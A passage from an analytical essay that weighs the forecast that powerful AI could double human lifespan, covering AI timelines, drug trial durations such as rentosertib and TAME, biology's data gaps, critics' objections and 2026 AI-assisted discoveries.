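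Rejuvenating a body would take far more than restoring part of an eye, and most researchers doubt that one treatment could work in so many organs. Johnny Kim, who studies regeneration in Germany, has warned that reprogramming a large organ such as the heart could turn neighbouring cells cancerous. Sinclair hopes for widely available medicines that reverse "aspects of aging" within 20 years. Belmonte told Max that reversing any of the main features of ageing might take 30 years, and that he didn't expect to live to see it.

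These guesses are more favorable to premise A than the life-expectancy figures are. If Belmonte is right, biologists would still have about 70 years of the century left to build on the first successes. But neither man predicted lives of 150 years, and researchers in their field have a poor record of predicting its progress.

### When anyone would know

Someone aged 80 in 2037 would not turn 150 until 2107, so a doubling of lifespan by 2037 could only be a projection. Statisticians making that projection would have to assume death rates for ages that nobody had ever reached.

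Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, which gives that person until 2150. Both men agreed that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough in slowing ageing, probably by the middle of this century. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* Austad says Olshansky's study "changes nothing about our bet".

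## Whether AI can compress a century of medicine into a decade

The other two premises are that powerful AI arrives around 2026 or 2027 (premise C) and that it could then do a century's worth of biology in a decade or less (premise B). Each needs separate evidence, because an AI could outthink every biologist and still have to wait for the results of animal experiments.

### How close powerful AI is

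Amodei's guess covers all of 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early to call it wrong. AI already meets parts of his definition, which includes proving unsolved theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P versus NP and open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

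AI is further from meeting Amodei's definition when it has to work alone. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end of the proof. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the definition extends to tasks that take weeks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February.

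Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, set out in late 2025 what Amodei's date would require. It was testing a slightly narrower forecast, "late 2026 or early 2027", which Anthropic had given the White House in March 2025. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, powerful AI has to be able to automate AI research almost completely, nearly all the remote work at a given scientific lab, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. The post then works backwards from an arrival in March 2027:

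| Month | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed up research engineers 1.8 times; usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Speed them up almost 3 times; usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed them up about 5 times; usually complete tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Automate research engineering, fully or nearly |
| February 2027 | Automate all AI research, fully or nearly |
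| March 2027 | Meet Amodei's definition |

Redwood Research gave this about a 6 per cent chance, mainly because the length of tasks AI can complete would have to grow much faster than it had been. The post counts the forecast as false if AI clearly can't do any of the three kinds of work by July 2027.

A 26 per cent share in August looks well short of this schedule, but the share was growing very fast. If it followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve and kept its pace from February to August, Claude would lead about 92 per cent of Anthropic's AI research by February 2027, when the schedule requires nearly all of it. This calculation is fragile because it uses only two data points, both based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and because the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate. Still, it is some reason to put the odds higher than Redwood did in 2025.

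Amodei's dates have slipped a little. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further, with a "very strong chance" of it coming within a few years. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for another "year or two", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The second half of that range falls after the Davos deadline.

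The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November 2026 debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a higher bar than powerful AI if it includes physical jobs. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is easier to compare with Amodei's estimate.

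Physical work is the most obvious thing AI still does badly. This counts against premise B, but not against premise C, because Amodei defines powerful AI as having no body. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. A factory robot repeats the same movements, while a lab worker constantly makes small decisions based on faint signals. Robots already do some simple lab tasks, but Transformer estimated that machines able to handle a wriggling mouse pup are years or even decades away. Until then, a country of geniuses would need many human technicians.

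### One drug, from target to patients

Rentosertib is a useful test of premise B because Insilico Medicine used AI from the start of its development. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used one AI program to identify the enzyme TNIK as the target and another to design a molecule to block it, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

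AI saves time in this early work. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company's records for getting from nothing to a drug candidate were 9 to 18 months. "But after that," he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

The first real test of whether rentosertib works was a Phase 2a trial. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports that 71 patients at 22 sites in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air someone can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. The result is promising but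 not secure, because the three dose groups and the placebo group had only about 18 people each, and several patients developed liver injuries.

Insilico then skipped Phase 2b, the larger trial that often comes next, and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping it probably saved more time than anything AI contributed after the discovery stage, and any company willing to take the risk could have tried the same with a drug that chemists had found without AI.

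In the Phase 3 trial, which is conventional, about 320 patients over 40 will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico announced that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be late 2029 or 2030. This last stage would take at least twice as long as the slowest of Insilico's record searches for a drug candidate. So far, rentosertib is evidence that AI can speed up drug discovery, but not that it can get treatments to patients much sooner.

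Amodei could fairly reply that he has better drugs in mind, with effects large enough to show up in small trials. Better drugs would reduce the number of patients needed and the time it takes to enrol them, but a trial that measures lungs after 52 weeks still lasts at least 52 weeks. AI can also speed up the paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes a letter to investors in which Anthropic's founders say their work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That would save useful time, but only after the patients have finished taking the drug.

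### Testing a drug against ageing

Doctors can see lung damage within weeks, but they have no such quick measure of ageing. The proposed TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin), led by Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, would instead take six years. Under the American Federation for Aging Research's plan, more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 would take part at 14 US research centres. Researchers would test whether metformin delays heart disease, cancer, dementia and death compared with a placebo.

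The trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, and Barzilai spent the decade after 2015 looking for the money. Metformin is an old, cheap diabetes drug, so pharmaceutical companies have little reason to fund it. AI can't make up for a missing sponsor, although a trial of a new patented drug would have a better chance of finding one.

Amodei's argument that powerful drugs prove themselves quickly is also weaker for ageing. Suppose a drug halves the rate of ageing. In the previous section's model, it would double or nearly double the lifespan of people who took it from birth. If people start it late in life, the benefit builds up slowly. After one year their risk of death is only about 4 per cent lower than it would have been without the drug, and after six years about 24 per cent lower.

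Suppose that 3,000 people aged 72 join a six-year trial and half of them get the drug. The model gives about 300 deaths in the placebo group and 260 in the drug group, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. So a drug capable of doubling lifespan could fail a trial the size of TAME if the researchers counted only deaths. This is a good reason to count new illnesses as well, as Barzilai plans to. A drug that reversed ageing rather than just slowing it would show its effect sooner.

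Each such trial would take six years, plus time for enrolment and analysis, so researchers could comfortably fit only one into the decade. They would have little time to learn from the result and try something better.

### The data that biology lacks

Many scientists think the difficulties begin long before clinical trials. Language models learned from enormous amounts of existing text, and developers can check many of their answers almost at once. Checking is even easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof. Biology has no comparable data or means of checking answers for most of what goes wrong in an ageing body.

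AlphaFold is an exception that illustrates the objection. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a large, well-organised collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out. DeepMind also knew exactly what form the answer should take, and biologists already had ways to check it. Transformer pointed out that there is no equivalent "Cancer Data Bank". Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell.

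Existing records would be of limited help. The chemist Derek Lowe has written that his field has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can. Some of the missing information would be hard to collect. Researchers have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they can't watch the same tumour cell evolve, and cells in a dish don't behave like a tumour in a body. Kimmel pointed out that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans on a large scale, which bears more directly on Amodei's prediction.

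The AI products already in hospitals fit this pattern. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) cites a count of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which 723 are for radiology. X-rays and scans come in standard digital formats, and many of the questions about them have clear answers, such as whether an image contains a nodule.

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thinks biology needs many narrow models because, unlike language, it doesn't follow the same rules throughout. Angelo (2026) quotes him as saying that, with or without AI, people are "like a toddler in the language of biology".

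Amodei answers that powerful AI would produce the missing data by directing experiments. This is reasonable for effects that researchers can measure in cells or mice within weeks, but much weaker for those that take years to appear. AI companies seem to take the data shortage seriously. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* summarises a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been asking biotechnology companies for drug data, and that Anthropic opened its own laboratory in San Francisco in spring 2026.

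### The doctors' objections and Amodei's reply

In August 2026 The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* collected scientists' objections to promises that AI would cure cancer. The best-known critic was Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine and considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Amprazis (2026), in *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;*, Topol's point is that after all these years of AI, medicine still hasn't cured simpler diseases such as diabetes. The critics added that AlphaFold, though important, had not led to a cure.

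That is a fair complaint about the companies' record. Amodei said much the same that month in a post reproduced by Willison (2026): "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". But it is weak evidence against premise B, which is about AI more capable than any that existed in August 2026.

The objections about time are harder to answer. When Amodei told prospective investors in November that four major diseases might be gone in less than a decade, Topol, who described himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called it "impossible". Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, agreed with Topol. Marcus (2026) collected further replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei*. Ricks thought it "not likely" and expected steady, incremental progress, because "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company,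 noted that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought a more realistic aim was to make advanced cancer a chronic disease, like HIV. All of them were discussing cures, which would not be enough to double lifespan even if they came on time.

In June, Amodei wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI in place of some tests. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need not test it on several animal species. It might also choose doses more accurately, or simulate some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. For ageing, he hopes AI will help develop surrogate endpoints, which are measurements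 that regulators would accept instead of waiting for illness or death.

Without such reforms, he wrote, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". His ten-year timeline therefore depends on how quickly governments change their rules as well as on how clever AI becomes. He opened the same essay by complaining about how slowly governments move.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, agrees with Amodei that trials need reform, but she wants more and faster early trials in people, while he wants trials to demand less. Teslo points out that raising the odds that a drug works doesn't make proving it any faster. A trial that tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to follow them for five years. Surrogate endpoints could shorten the wait, but researchers would first need slow human trials to validate them, as they would for biomarkers of ageing.

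### What AI discovered in 2026

The best evidence for Amodei's view comes from the laboratory. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, operating a set of specialised models and research tools, had designed new proteins that bind to several chosen targets. DeepTech describes this as an experimental result. Designing such proteins is an early step in making some drugs, so this is an example of faster discovery, but no patients have been involved yet.

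A day later Moderna and Merck announced that their personalised cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a Phase 3 trial for melanoma. The companies use machine learning to help design each patient's vaccine. The result is progress in treatment, but it isn't evidence that recent AI sped it up, because, as Transformer notes, human trials had begun before ChatGPT came out.

In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. If the system proves useful for editing genes, it would be the kind of tool that Amodei thinks drives most biological progress.

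Credit for the CRISPR-like discovery is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The *New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

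Even if Claude deserves all the credit, it was searching data that people had already collected, which is the kind of task AI should do best. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, a question that took biologists twenty years to answer for CRISPR. AI may well answer it much faster, but that will involve experiments, and a treatment would come later still, so for now the case shows at most that AI can speed up discovery.

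### How large a speed-up to expect

Few people have estimated how much AI will speed up medicine as a whole. The most famous figure for science in general came from a PhD student at MIT, who claimed that scientists with an AI tool had discovered 44 per cent more materials than those without it. The Argument recounts that the paper turned out to be a fraud. Even the invented figure was far below the tenfold speedup Amodei predicts.

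Most AI experts in one survey expected slower progress than the leaders of AI labs do, according to Emma Pierson's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). Pierson, who advised on the survey, is a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored. She carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, so she has every reason to hope he is right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *How AI could slow scientific progress* that AI could even hold science back if it increases output without dealing with bottlenecks such as undetected errors.

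The chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which would make it 1.5 times as fast. This is one executive's guess, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. If AI found every drug candidate instantly and the regulatory process still took Amodei's figure of seven to eight years, development would take about seven and a half years, a speed-up of 1.6 times. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole process, including trials, to take about 14 months.

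The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because his tenfold speedup refers to how often major discoveries happen, not how long each drug takes to develop. Companies could develop ten times as many drugs at once, each taking eight years, and patients might have a very large number of new treatments by the late 2030s. But nearly all of them would come from a single round of development, so researchers would have had almost no chance to use the results of the first anti-ageing drugs in people to design the next ones.
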